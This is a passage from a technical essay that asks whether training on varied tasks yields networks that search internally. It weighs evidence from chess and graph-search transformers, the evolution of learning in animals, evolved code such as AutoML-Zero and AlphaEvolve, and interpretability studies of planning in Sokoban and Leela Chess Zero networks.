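Later networks have narrowed the gap. Monroe and colleagues trained one with 191 million parameters and a design suited to the geometry of the board. It reached 2,466 Elo and solved 97.2% of the puzzles, while Ruoss's network reached 2,299 and solved 94.2% in the same comparison. Monroe's network also used about a third as much computation per move. It still reached 2,374 when it played its top-ranked move from a single pass, without comparing moves by their predicted results. Its training games came from an earlier network that searched 600 positions per move.

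Miłosz and colleagues then trained this network further by having it play itself without search. Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. Reachability limited the gains, because this kind of training reinforces only moves that the network plays. It recovered no solution that the original network had given less than about a 5% probability. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost roughly 260 Elo, so puzzle scores are a poor measure of playing strength.

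### Learning to search a graph

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce a search without a teacher's search to learn from. They gave small transformers a start, a goal and a list of one-way links between points. The network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. This is the same problem as finding a proof by chaining simple if-then statements.

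Networks trained on ordinary random graphs, where the goal is usually one or two steps away, did badly on longer paths. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a "balanced" training set in which every distance was equally common and simple clues, such as the number of links at a point, didn't reveal the answer. After training on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 points each, a six-layer network solved new graphs almost perfectly.

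They then looked for the network's method by disturbing one connection at a time and tracing which ones affected the answer. In most cases the network kept a record of which points could be reached from each point, and merged these records from layer to layer. This is probably a search in the 2019 sense, since it explores many routes at once and picks a step according to whether it leads to the goal. But a network trained on distances up to 12 could handle only 13 and 14 in addition. It hadn't learned to merge the largest records available, because nothing in training required it.

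Saparov and colleagues trained networks to search graphs, with 14 runs for each maximum graph size, each using a different random starting point and 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell toward zero. Larger networks reached a mediocre solution faster but were not consistently better at improving on it. Letting the network write out a depth-first search reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled as the graphs grew. A large enough network can represent a search for these graphs, so the obstacle was evidently learning it through training.

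Later work suggests that the right sequence of examples can help training find an algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler question of whether two points are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can trace connections of up to 3ᴸ steps, or 9 steps with two layers. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 points was almost perfect on similar graphs. It failed nearly every time on two separate chains of ten points, even though no connection in them is longer than 9 steps.

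The network had learned to guess that two points are connected if both have many links. Training examples with connections too long for it to trace had rewarded this shortcut. When Ye and colleagues removed those examples, the same network learned a method that also worked on the chains. When all the training examples were too easy, however, the network failed on longer connections. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) likewise reports near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalization on separate chains.

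Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a simplified transformer can learn to search a hidden tree without any examples of searching. It gets a reward only when it finds the goal. It first trains on trees one level deep, where it learns to back out of a dead end and try another branch. It then trains on trees two levels deep, where it learns to back out of a whole branch after trying everything in it. After that, it can search deeper trees. The order matters because rewards are harder to find by chance in deeper trees. By a rough calculation, a program that always goes down at random and can't back out finds the goal half the time in a two-way tree with one level, but once in 1,024 tries on average with ten levels.

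Ma and Sojoudi prove a similar result for graphs, using worked examples of depth-first search and a network whose first layer is fixed in advance. Both proofs concern small, specially arranged networks. They show that gradient methods can produce a network that searches, given suitable intermediate tasks, but developers rarely know which intermediate tasks would suit something like medical advice.

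### Telling a fixed policy from a search

The chess results suggest that strong play need not involve search, since a single pass through a network now reaches 2,374 Elo. They also suggest that a fixed policy is an inefficient imitation of search, since it needs billions of examples and fails sooner on unfamiliar cases. Both may be true of chess, but the second point matters more for the argument, which depends on tasks too varied to prepare for in advance.

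In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested the second reading directly. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network came third of six in ordinary chess. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces at the start, it came fifth, although more than 99% of its moves were still legal. In Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king, it came last.

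Against opponents on Lichess, however, the network did about as well at Chess960 (1,571) as at ordinary chess (1,550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and so play worse when the pieces are shuffled, whereas Stockfish searches as usual. Horde is a less useful test because it changes the goal for one side. Standard Stockfish can't play it, so the researchers had to use a modified version.

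Failure on new cases also doesn't rule out search. Saparov's network searched and still failed at distances above 14. To tell a search from a fixed policy, it helps to separate problems longer than those in training from problems of the same length in an unfamiliar arrangement. A search with a limited horizon should fail on the longer problems but handle the new arrangement, as long as the rules and the goal are the same. A fixed policy should do worse wherever similar cases were rare in training, even if the problem is short.

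The most direct evidence about a particular system would come from its internals. If a network records a move it might make two turns from now, and changing that record changes its current move in the way the new plan would require, the network is looking ahead. The record alone isn't sufficient evidence, since the network might not use it. Where nobody can inspect the internals, developers can freeze the parameters and give the system more steps per answer. If its answers keep improving with more steps, especially on unfamiliar problems, that would be evidence of search, unless the developers built the search in themselves. Developers can also measure how much more training data the system needs as they add new kinds of problem. A fixed policy should need more data for each kind, while a general search should need little more once it has learned the rules.

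## Testing the argument on evolution

Natural selection is the standard example of an outer search that returned an optimizer. Genes change at random, and the variants that leave more descendants become common. This process has no foresight, yet it produced human brains, which can imagine several courses of action, predict where each would lead, and choose among them. An outer search therefore doesn't have to be able to plan in order to find a planner.

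In this example, the returned program is a genome together with the body it builds, and one lifetime is one run of the program. The existence of people who plan shows that two premises hold for natural selection. The space of possible genomes contains planners, and selection could reach them despite the resources a brain uses and the steps needed to evolve one. To explain why planners evolved, the argument also assumes that selection was strong, that ancestral conditions were too varied for stored responses, and that short genetic programs had an advantage. Any of these three premises could be false even though planners exist, so they need separate evidence.

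### A gradual path to planning

A half-built search procedure may be useless, which would make an optimizer hard to reach by small steps. In *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that animals got past this obstacle because even a little planning helps.

One of their examples is a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1915. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. She did this forty times. A wasp from another colony of the same species seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the second wasp may only have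 had slightly better rules. They guess that a spider, with perhaps 50,000 neurons, builds its web by something like a recipe, whereas a beaver has enough brain to picture what another branch would do to a leak. (They admit that they are not beaver experts.)

Their evidence for a gradual path is the energy that brains use. They argue that if flexible thinking had been useless below the human level, a mouse's brain would have stayed the size of a spider's. This is only partly convincing because the size of a mouse's brain is a poor measure of how much it plans. A mouse also needs neurons for its senses and for controlling a much larger body.

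Animals that evolved planning also kept fixed responses. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes instincts and planning as two ways an outer optimizer can train an intelligence. People have both, and they plan their meals but pull a hand off a hot stove before considering alternatives.

### When learning pays

Hubinger and colleagues' contrast between plants and animals is weak evidence about variety, because plants and animals differ in too many other ways. For example, a plant can't move to better soil, so even if it could plan, it would have few ways to act on its plans.

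Biologists have studied the narrower question of when an animal does better by learning than by inheriting a response. In a 1991 model, David Stephens separated change between generations from change within a lifetime. If the environment never changes, an inherited response is always right and learning is wasted effort. If it changes from one moment to the next, learning is useless because past experience doesn't help predict the future. Learning is better when the environment changes between generations but stays stable enough within an animal's lifetime for early experience to be useful later.

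As an invented example, suppose a fly has to choose between two foods, one of which is bad. An inherited preference picks the good food in a fraction F of generations. A fly that relies on experience picks it a fraction R of the time, and the ability to learn costs as much as a fraction c of wrong choices. Learning then pays when

R − c > F.

With R at 0.9 and c at 0.05, learning outperforms an inherited preference that is right in fewer than 85% of generations. With R at 0.6, the threshold drops to 55%. With R at 0.5, it drops to 45%, and learning never outperforms the better of two fixed preferences, which is right at least half the time.

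Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, tested both factors on fruit flies. One experiment ran for 30 generations and varied how fixed the best action was and how reliable experience was. Whether the flies evolved to learn depended on the combination of the two. In another, either smell or colour was the reliable signal. After 40 generations, flies learned better about the signal that had been reliable where they evolved than about the other one.

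Such direct tests are rare. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) remarked that biologists have few hard facts about how learning evolves. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) reported that theorists agreed that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial. They also pointed out that models define change differently, and that comparing living species requires assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable.

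These results add a condition to premise 3. Varied tasks favour working out a response at run time only if the situation contains enough reliable information to do so. Two training sets with the same N in the toy model could therefore differ in whether internal search is worthwhile.

The length of a run also matters. In the simulations of *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, organisms could learn efficiently within 20 time steps, which is 4% of a 500-step life but 40% of a 50-step life. Learning was less likely to evolve in the short-lived organisms, especially where the environment changed slowly or only slightly, because natural selection could then keep inherited responses up to date.

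Flies have also evolved better learning in an experiment where the same fruit was the right place to lay eggs in every generation, so variety can't explain the improvement. Presumably selection hadn't yet brought the flies' inherited preference close to perfect, so learning still helped. A program found by gradient descent might benefit from internal search for the same reason, but the benefit would shrink as training improved its stored responses.

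Even animals that learn go back to stored responses when they can. *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits* models foragers that can turn what they have learned into habits. Habits take longer to form when rewards are less predictable, and they can be a disadvantage when rapid environmental change is combined with other conditions.

### The cost of being able to learn

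The benefits of learning have to outweigh its drawbacks, as those of internal search do in premise 5. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for better learning and found in 2003 that the flies' larvae competed less well than other larvae. Burger, Kolß and colleagues found a trade-off between learning and lifespan in *Learning ability and longevity* (2008). Flies from lines with better learning died sooner, and long-lived flies showed almost 40% less learning ability early in life, although this difference disappeared with age.

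These disadvantages come with the ability to learn, whether or not a fly ever uses it. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) looked for a further loss of fitness in animals that repeatedly have to use their learning, compared with genetically identical animals that don't. This operating cost is the closer counterpart of the run-time computation a program needs each time it searches. The disadvantages of having the ability are more like the parameters set aside in a network for a search procedure.

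Faster learning doesn't always have large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps that learned faster after ten generations of artificial selection, though their brains were no larger than those of other wasps. The researchers compared the wasps' lifespan, fat reserves, body size and fertility, and found only modest trade-offs.

A fly that learns to avoid a smell changes the strength of an association. It doesn't compare plans, so it isn't an optimizer by the 2019 definition. The fly experiments therefore support the same part of the argument as the experiments on in-context learning, in which varied tasks led networks to work out answers instead of storing them. Neither set shows that selection goes on to produce a planner.

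### The genomic bottleneck

Premise 4 is that the outer search favours short programs, and natural selection is under unusually strong pressure to do so. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that a genome is far too small to specify the wiring of a large brain. Any evolved instructions for building a brain must pass through this "genomic bottleneck" in each generation.

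The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four letters and takes two bits to store, so the genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The neocortex alone (the folded outer layer of the brain) has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The table compares these figures with those for a roundworm and Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024. The Llama figures use 16 bits per parameter.

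| System | Bits the outer search can set | Connections | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 200 million | about 7,000 | about 29,000 |
| Human | 6 billion | over 100 trillion | less than 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 trillion | 405 billion parameters | 16 |

The worm has 302 neurons, so naming the two ends of a connection takes about 18 bits. Its genome could hold a full list of these connections more than a thousand times over. The human genome has only one bit for every 17,000 synapses. It can't list every connection, so it must contain rules for growing a brain and adjusting it through experience.

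Steven Byrnes uses the same comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) to argue that people learn almost everything they know within their lifetimes. He adds that the number of synapses overstates what a brain stores, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would hold no information. But he thinks the conclusion holds even under very conservative assumptions. If only one synapse in a thousand held a single bit, the total would still be about 17 times the size of the genome.

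However, a short set of rules need not describe a search. Zador and three colleagues tested the bottleneck on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They trained a small network to generate the connections of a much larger one. The small network could be several orders of magnitude smaller than the large one. Before any training of its own, the large network sometimes performed almost as well as a fully trained one. Some of these large networks recognized images, which doesn't require comparing plans, so a tight bottleneck can produce a compact fixed policy.

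The bottleneck also can't explain why brains became large. It matters only once a brain has too many connections to list, so it hardly constrains an animal like the roundworm. At most, it explains why the wiring of a large brain has to come from general rules and learning.

Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it sets each parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues mention that this difference might make evolution more likely to produce optimizers. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does, and that gradient descent can store enormous numbers of patterns.

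They offer a "wild guess" about what this does to a network like Llama. It has 126 layers with about four sequential operations each, so it performs roughly 500 steps in sequence for each token, the word or piece of a word that it outputs. They suspect the network is mostly a huge collection of fairly shallow memorized patterns, with some deeper structures among them. They thought the models of 2025 were less shallow. But two of the best-known defenders of the evolutionary comparison regard the pull toward short programs as weaker in training than in evolution.

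### One success and many other lineages

Hubinger and colleagues call human evolution an "evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", but they don't expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny. Human evolution shows that selection can produce a planner, but a single case is weak evidence that strong search tends to produce one.

Most organisms are evidence against the argument. Hubinger and colleagues themselves describe most organisms as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. No bacteria, fungi or plants are planners, though they have undergone plenty of selection. A bacterial lineage that divides once a day goes through about 9,000 generations in 25 years, which is roughly one human generation. If strong selection were enough to produce planners, we would expect many more kinds of organisms to plan.

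A defender of the argument can reply that the other premises are false in those lineages. A single cell has little room for a search procedure, and a plant has few actions to choose from. When organisms reproduce every day, natural selection can make much of the adjustment, as it did for the short-lived simulated organisms. This reply is reasonable, but it makes evolution much harder to use as a test. Someone would have to measure how varied and how predictable each lineage's environment was, and how much computation its members could support, without relying on whether they evolved to plan. Otherwise we could call an environment "varied enough" just because planners evolved there, and no lineage could count against the argument.

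It's unclear how many times evolution has produced an optimizer. Arbital refers to selection producing a planning mind "in one case". Yudkowsky and Soares write that selection has found what they call wantlike behaviour "over and over", but they find a minimal form of it even in thermostats. By the 2019 definition, thermostats aren't optimizers, and spiders probably aren't either. Beavers might be, if they compare ways of stopping a leak rather than only responding to it by a flexible rule.

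Our own existence also biases the sample. Suppose that natural selection produces planners on half of all planets with life. Alternatively, suppose it does so on one in a billion. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely planners are lives on a planet where they evolved. Finding planners in our own ancestry is therefore what we should expect on either hypothesis. (Some theories of this kind of reasoning treat one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, and they would favour the first.)

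Lineages that didn't lead to us are better evidence, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). The ancestors of octopuses and vertebrates separated more than 500 million years ago, when they had simple nervous systems at most. Octopuses can open jars and find their way through mazes, and most of this ability must have evolved independently of ours. This suggests that flexible problem-solving isn't a fluke once animals have nerve cells and versatile bodies, but it doesn't show how much luck it took to evolve those. That may not matter much for predicting the results of training, since developers supply the network at the start. But to count octopuses as a second case of evolution producing an optimizer, we would need to know whether they compare plans, which is hard to tell from behaviour alone, even for a wasp.

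### Whether training resembles evolution

Even if selection tends to produce planners, this supports a prediction about AI only if training is like selection in the respects that matter. Byrnes thinks training is more like learning within a lifetime. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the engineers, the genome to the code they write, learning from birth to adulthood to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained program. If he is right, evolution's success in finding a brain that can plan is evidence about what engineers might build, but not about what gradient descent might find.

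Byrnes expects people to design the core learning procedure of a human-level AI themselves. He argues that automated search is best for programs that take little computation to run but are very complicated, such as image classifiers, which must handle the shape and colour of every kind of truck. Learning procedures take a lot of computation to run but work by a few general principles, so people can write them. Also, if each candidate needed months to build up its understanding of the world, a search over learning procedures would get perhaps dozens of bits of information on any human timescale, which is enough to adjust a few settings but not to design a learning procedure from scratch.

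He also expects a program found by automated search to run inefficiently. If it needs to sort a list or store something in memory, it has to do so using the matrix multiplications that neural networks perform, while ordinary code could do the same thing many orders of magnitude faster. This adds to the run time in premise 5, but how much depends on the procedure. For instance, the method that Saparov's transformers learned for searching graphs suits a transformer's operations well.

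Byrnes is also writing about a more capable kind of program than an optimizer in the 2019 sense. He doubts that training will return a program that can keep building its understanding of the world without further training. A network could compare plans without coming close to this ability.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to a different inference, that AI will make a sudden jump because human civilization did. He describes evolution as a process on two levels. A brain that makes two small adjustments a second will make about 1.2 billion of them in 20 years, after which the animal dies and natural selection takes a single step. Almost everything the animal learned is lost. This changed once people could pass knowledge on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived, culture would accumulate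 information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

Hubinger and colleagues attribute people's large lead over other species to their ability to optimize within their own brains. If Pope is right, much of that lead comes from accumulated culture, which weakens this piece of evidence for the power of internal search. A planner without that culture might have only a modest advantage over an animal with good instincts.

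By Pope's numbers, natural selection took one step for every billion steps of learning. Almost all the available computation was therefore at run time, which favoured doing the work there. In machine learning, most of the computation has usually gone to the outer search. Pope doubts that giving an inner learner many times the resources of the outer search would be efficient. He cites a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and a later paper that got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation.

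Pope concludes that forecasts of AI progress should not refer to evolution at all. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, because the mechanism is never exactly the same. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist defends the comparison by saying that evolution is the only example of an outer search producing general intelligence. Being the only example is a good reason to look at evolution first, but it doesn't make evolution a close match.

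Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, defends the comparison mathematically. Under a few assumptions, the average change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Gradient descent is much more efficient because it calculates its gradient directly, but both processes improve by following a gradient. On this view, what a trained network picks up from its prompt corresponds to an animal's learning.

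Others compare training to selective breeding. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* does so in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Their book uses evolution mainly to argue about goals, since selection shaped people to reproduce but they use contraception. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, likewise compare AI development to domestication, and argue that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. A breeder's influence over what the animals are like may matter a great deal for their goals, but it matters less for whether they plan. A breeder who wants dogs that can manage a flock on unfamiliar ground may get cleverer dogs without ever having thought about planning, while breeding sheep for more wool won't make them cleverer.

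Byrnes and Buckman disagree about whether training is more like evolution or learning within a lifetime, but each comparison fits a different part of the argument. Training resembles evolution in that it returns a program that then has to handle new situations on its own, and the claim that varied tasks favor optimizers depends on this. It resembles lifetime learning in how much it can store. With trillions of bits available, there is far less pressure to replace stored responses with a short general procedure. The balance of computation between training and use was another clear difference from evolution, but it has become less clear now that language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

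## Testing the argument on evolved code and trained networks

Ordinary computer code is easier to judge than an octopus, because anyone can read it and see whether it searches. Several groups have used an outer search to produce code, and some of the resulting programs are optimizers by the 2019 definition, though in most of these cases the researchers had asked for an optimizer.

Suppose a program's score is the best packing of circles it can find in 100 seconds. This score directly rewards searching for packings, so getting a program that searches doesn't show that optimizers also appear when the score doesn't directly reward search. Evidence for the argument has to come from tasks scored on something else, such as labelling pictures correctly, where the returned program searches because searching helps.

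### Learning algorithms evolved from empty programs

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved whole learning algorithms. Each program has three parts. Setup runs once at the start, Predict gives an answer for each example, and Learn runs after the program receives the correct answer. Evolution starts with all three parts empty. It repeatedly takes ten programs at random from a population of 100 to 1,000, copies the best one, usually makes a random change to the copy, and removes the oldest program from the population. The instructions are roughly high-school-level mathematical operations, and none of them computes a derivative.

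In one experiment, small "teacher" networks with random weights supplied the correct answers. When evolution scored programs on a single teacher, it returned a program with that teacher's weights written into the code. When it scored them on many teachers, such as 100, it returned a program that starts with random weights, measures its error on each example, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Its 14 instructions carry out gradient descent by backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network.

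Each teacher has 72 weights, so a program that stored 100 teachers would need 7,200 numbers and would still have to infer from the answers which teacher it had. The experiments on in-context learning involved the same choice between storing answers and computing them, but here the result is code that people can read.

Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, and the evolved program uses it to look for weights that give a small error. The fit with their definition is slightly loose because the code computes the error but never the overall score whose slope it follows, and it never compares two sets of weights and keeps the better one. The program would be a poor example of search in Vendrov's narrower sense.

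The designers also gave evolution a good deal of help. They supplied the Learn part and ran it after every example, so evolution had a ready place to put a learning procedure. In this experiment they allowed only the operations that such a network needs, and fixed the length of each part to that of a known solution. This makes the case closer to meta-learning, where engineers set learning as the task, than to the unplanned optimizer that the argument predicts. But evolution had the same Learn part when there was a single teacher, and it still stored the weights, so it was the variety of teachers that led it to a learning procedure.

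In a second experiment, Real and colleagues allowed programs of any length and many more operations. They scored each program on one to ten tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart in tiny pictures. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program did better on new pairs of objects than a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best program also used gradient descent, with some refinements. It classified 84.1% of full-sized pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network.

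They also measured how rare such programs are, which gives a rough value for f, the number of bits needed to find a searcher in the toy model. For the easy problem of fitting a linear formula, about one random program in 10 million was as good as a hand-written learner, which corresponds to 23 bits. This was in the restricted setting, so f would be higher for a search from scratch. For the teacher networks, random search found no solution, but evolution did. In the second experiment, the score rose through a series of partial improvements, so it seems evolution can reach learning algorithms in small steps.

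The evolved learners also encoded some information about their tasks. In runs that started from the working network, all 30 produced a learner that takes smaller and smaller steps when training was limited to ten passes through 800 examples, but only 3 of 30 did so with 100 passes. This supports the critic's objection that practical searchers depend on their domain, and that f therefore does too.

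### Code evolved with a language model

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, replaces random changes with edits proposed by a language model. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores each new version. The user also chooses whether to evolve a solution, a function that constructs one, or a search algorithm that runs for a fixed amount of time (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). This choice therefore often determines, before the run begins, whether the returned program will itself perform a search.

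AlphaEvolve's best-known result came from a search for ways to multiply small matrices (grids of numbers) using as few multiplications as possible. The search started from a standard optimizer that adjusts a candidate method by gradient descent. In 15 changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, a penalty for values far from whole or half numbers, and several other tricks. The resulting program found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. The evolved program is an optimizer, but so was the program it came from. The multiplication method it found is a fixed list of steps and does no searching.

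AlphaEvolve returned a much simpler program for Google's data centres, where the task was to decide which machine should run each job. The evolved function is a few lines long and scores each machine by how much of its free processor time and memory the job would take up. It keeps an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources from going to waste. A scheduler that engineers had already written compares the scores and picks the machine with the highest one, so the evolved function is only one part of a small optimizer.

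In another case, the inputs were varied and a search would have worked, but the developers ruled it out because it would have taken too long at run time. Large matrix multiplications run faster if the computer divides them into blocks of the right size, which depends on the shape of the input. A program can search for the right size, but it has to search again for each new shape. Novikov and colleagues therefore evolved a rule for choosing the size. They used half of the shapes that users had submitted to evolve the rule and the rest to test it, and multiplication ran 23% faster on average than with the rule that experts had written.

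Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of them about finding an object with some extreme property. In search mode, each evolved program receives the best object so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find a better one. The program is scored by the best object it finds. A call to the language model is slow and expensive, but one call can produce a program that tests millions of objects at little cost. Asking the model for such programs gave much better results than asking it for the object directly.

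The toy model helps explain this. With a single problem, N is 1, so a searcher is worthwhile only if it supplies more bits than it takes to find. Testing a million objects and keeping the best supplies about 20 bits. A language model can probably write a basic search program at its first attempt, having seen many in its training data, so finding one takes very few bits and one problem is enough to justify it. But because the language model could borrow the idea of searching from human programmers, AlphaEvolve is weaker evidence than *AutoML-Zero*, which relied on random changes.

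For some problems, Georgiev and colleagues used what they call generalizer mode, in which AlphaEvolve looks for a single program that works for every size. One of these problems uses a p × p × p grid of points that wraps around at its edges, where p is a prime number. The aim is to find a small set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. AlphaEvolve returned an explicit formula that gives such a set without comparing candidates, for every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4. For p = 29, the grid has 24,389 points and the formula gives a set of at most 6,833.

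AlphaEvolve returned searches for single problems and direct constructions for a whole range of them, the reverse of what premise 3 suggests. This isn't a fair test, because the researchers asked for different things in the two modes. The pattern probably also arises because the number of possible sets grows enormously with p, so a search covers a smaller share of them in the same amount of time, while a formula works just as well for large primes. Novikov and colleagues suspect that short construction programs suit highly symmetric solutions and that search suits the rest. The variety of the tasks may therefore matter less than whether the solutions share a pattern.

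Working on varied problems did help when the returned programs were themselves searches. In geometry, working on several sizes and dimensions together gave better results, because a heuristic that works well for one combination tends to be a good starting point for others.

Varied tasks exert this pull only if one program has to handle them all. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a mode in which related tasks share ideas during the outer search, but each task ends up with its own program, so adding tasks only adds programs. They used it to write fast code for graphics processors, and 87% of the programs matched or beat the standard versions. A different mode requires one program to do well on cases it has not seen. They used this mode to evolve the code of an agent that uses a language model to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few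 coloured grids. The agent's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 89.5%.

It is also unclear how much new structure these systems discover. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines 121 recorded runs of four open systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's overall design were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that a run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. On the mathematical problems, the best program was typically only six edits from the starting one.

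They then took programs from the middle of runs and let a standard tuning method adjust only the numbers in them, with 24 trials each. Tuning matched or beat the best program of the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases where they made the comparison. So late in a run, these searches mostly refine a design they already have. If the starting program searches, the final one probably will too, so finding search in the final program is little evidence of which designs the outer search would favour if it started from nothing.

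### How researchers look for a search inside a network

A trained network consists of a very large number of parameters, with no readable code. Researchers usually begin by guessing what a plan would have to contain, such as the direction a piece will move. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to read this from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. If the probe succeeds, they watch how the decoded plan changes as the network runs. Then they alter the activations to write in a different plan and check whether the network behaves accordingly.

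The last step is essential. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of language models, treats a plan that a probe can read as weaker evidence than a plan that changes the output when researchers replace it. In models of some sizes and designs, a probe could read a plan, but replacing it didn't change the output.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the level impossible to finish. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network on this game by reinforcement learning, which rewards success without showing the network how to achieve it. The network was built with no model of the game and no search procedure, but it had loops that let it repeat its computation several times before each move. It played very well,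 and as Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues also found in 2024, it played better with extra time to compute before moving.

Extra time could also help a set of heuristics, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count something as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

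The network stores 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. One probe uses these numbers to predict the direction in which a box will next leave the square, if any box ever does. Another predicts the direction from which the player will next enter. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn on the board, the decoded directions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the network ran 15 extra rounds of computation and the decoded plans became more accurate.

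To test whether the network uses these plans, they built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could take either. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the network then solved by the long route, and the share after random alterations of similar size.

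| Layer altered | Player's route | Player's route, random alteration | Box's route | Box's route, random alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random alterations varied a lot between trials, so the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is not very convincing. The other differences are hard to explain unless the network acts on the plans. During training, the network also began to benefit from extra time around the time the probes could read its plans well.

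The evidence that the network evaluates plans is less systematic. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network marks an obvious but blocked route, then replaces it with a longer one or sends a box to a different target. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism for this in a similar network. One set of connections extends a planned route square by square, using the change in position that each push would cause. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, and another route can then replace it.

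A network that works like this makes alternative plans, drops those that fail and acts on the one that remains. Its criterion is harder to identify, but seems to lie in where the routes begin and end and in the negative values at obstacles, not in a score that the network computes for each complete plan. Even so, this network and the ones that Saparov and colleagues trained to search graphs probably come closer to the 2019 definition than any others that researchers have reverse-engineered.

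Training rewarded solved puzzles and did not specify a procedure for finding routes, so the network's search was also a means to an end. But the conditions were unusually favourable to learning to plan, because every level has the same rules and needs a different solution, mistakes often make a level unsolvable, and the network can repeat its computation. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of a more ordinary design and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

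### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, examines Leela Chess Zero's network without its usual tree search. They selected puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves. They replaced the network's activations one square at a time and measured how much this changed its choice of first move. Replacing the activations at squares where later moves in the best line would land had unusually large effects. Blocking a single connection that carried information between squares also sharply reduced the network's preference for the right move.

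This shows look-ahead, meaning that the network uses information about future moves, but the researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They note that they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. The 2019 definition requires such a comparison, so the result does not show that Leela meets it.

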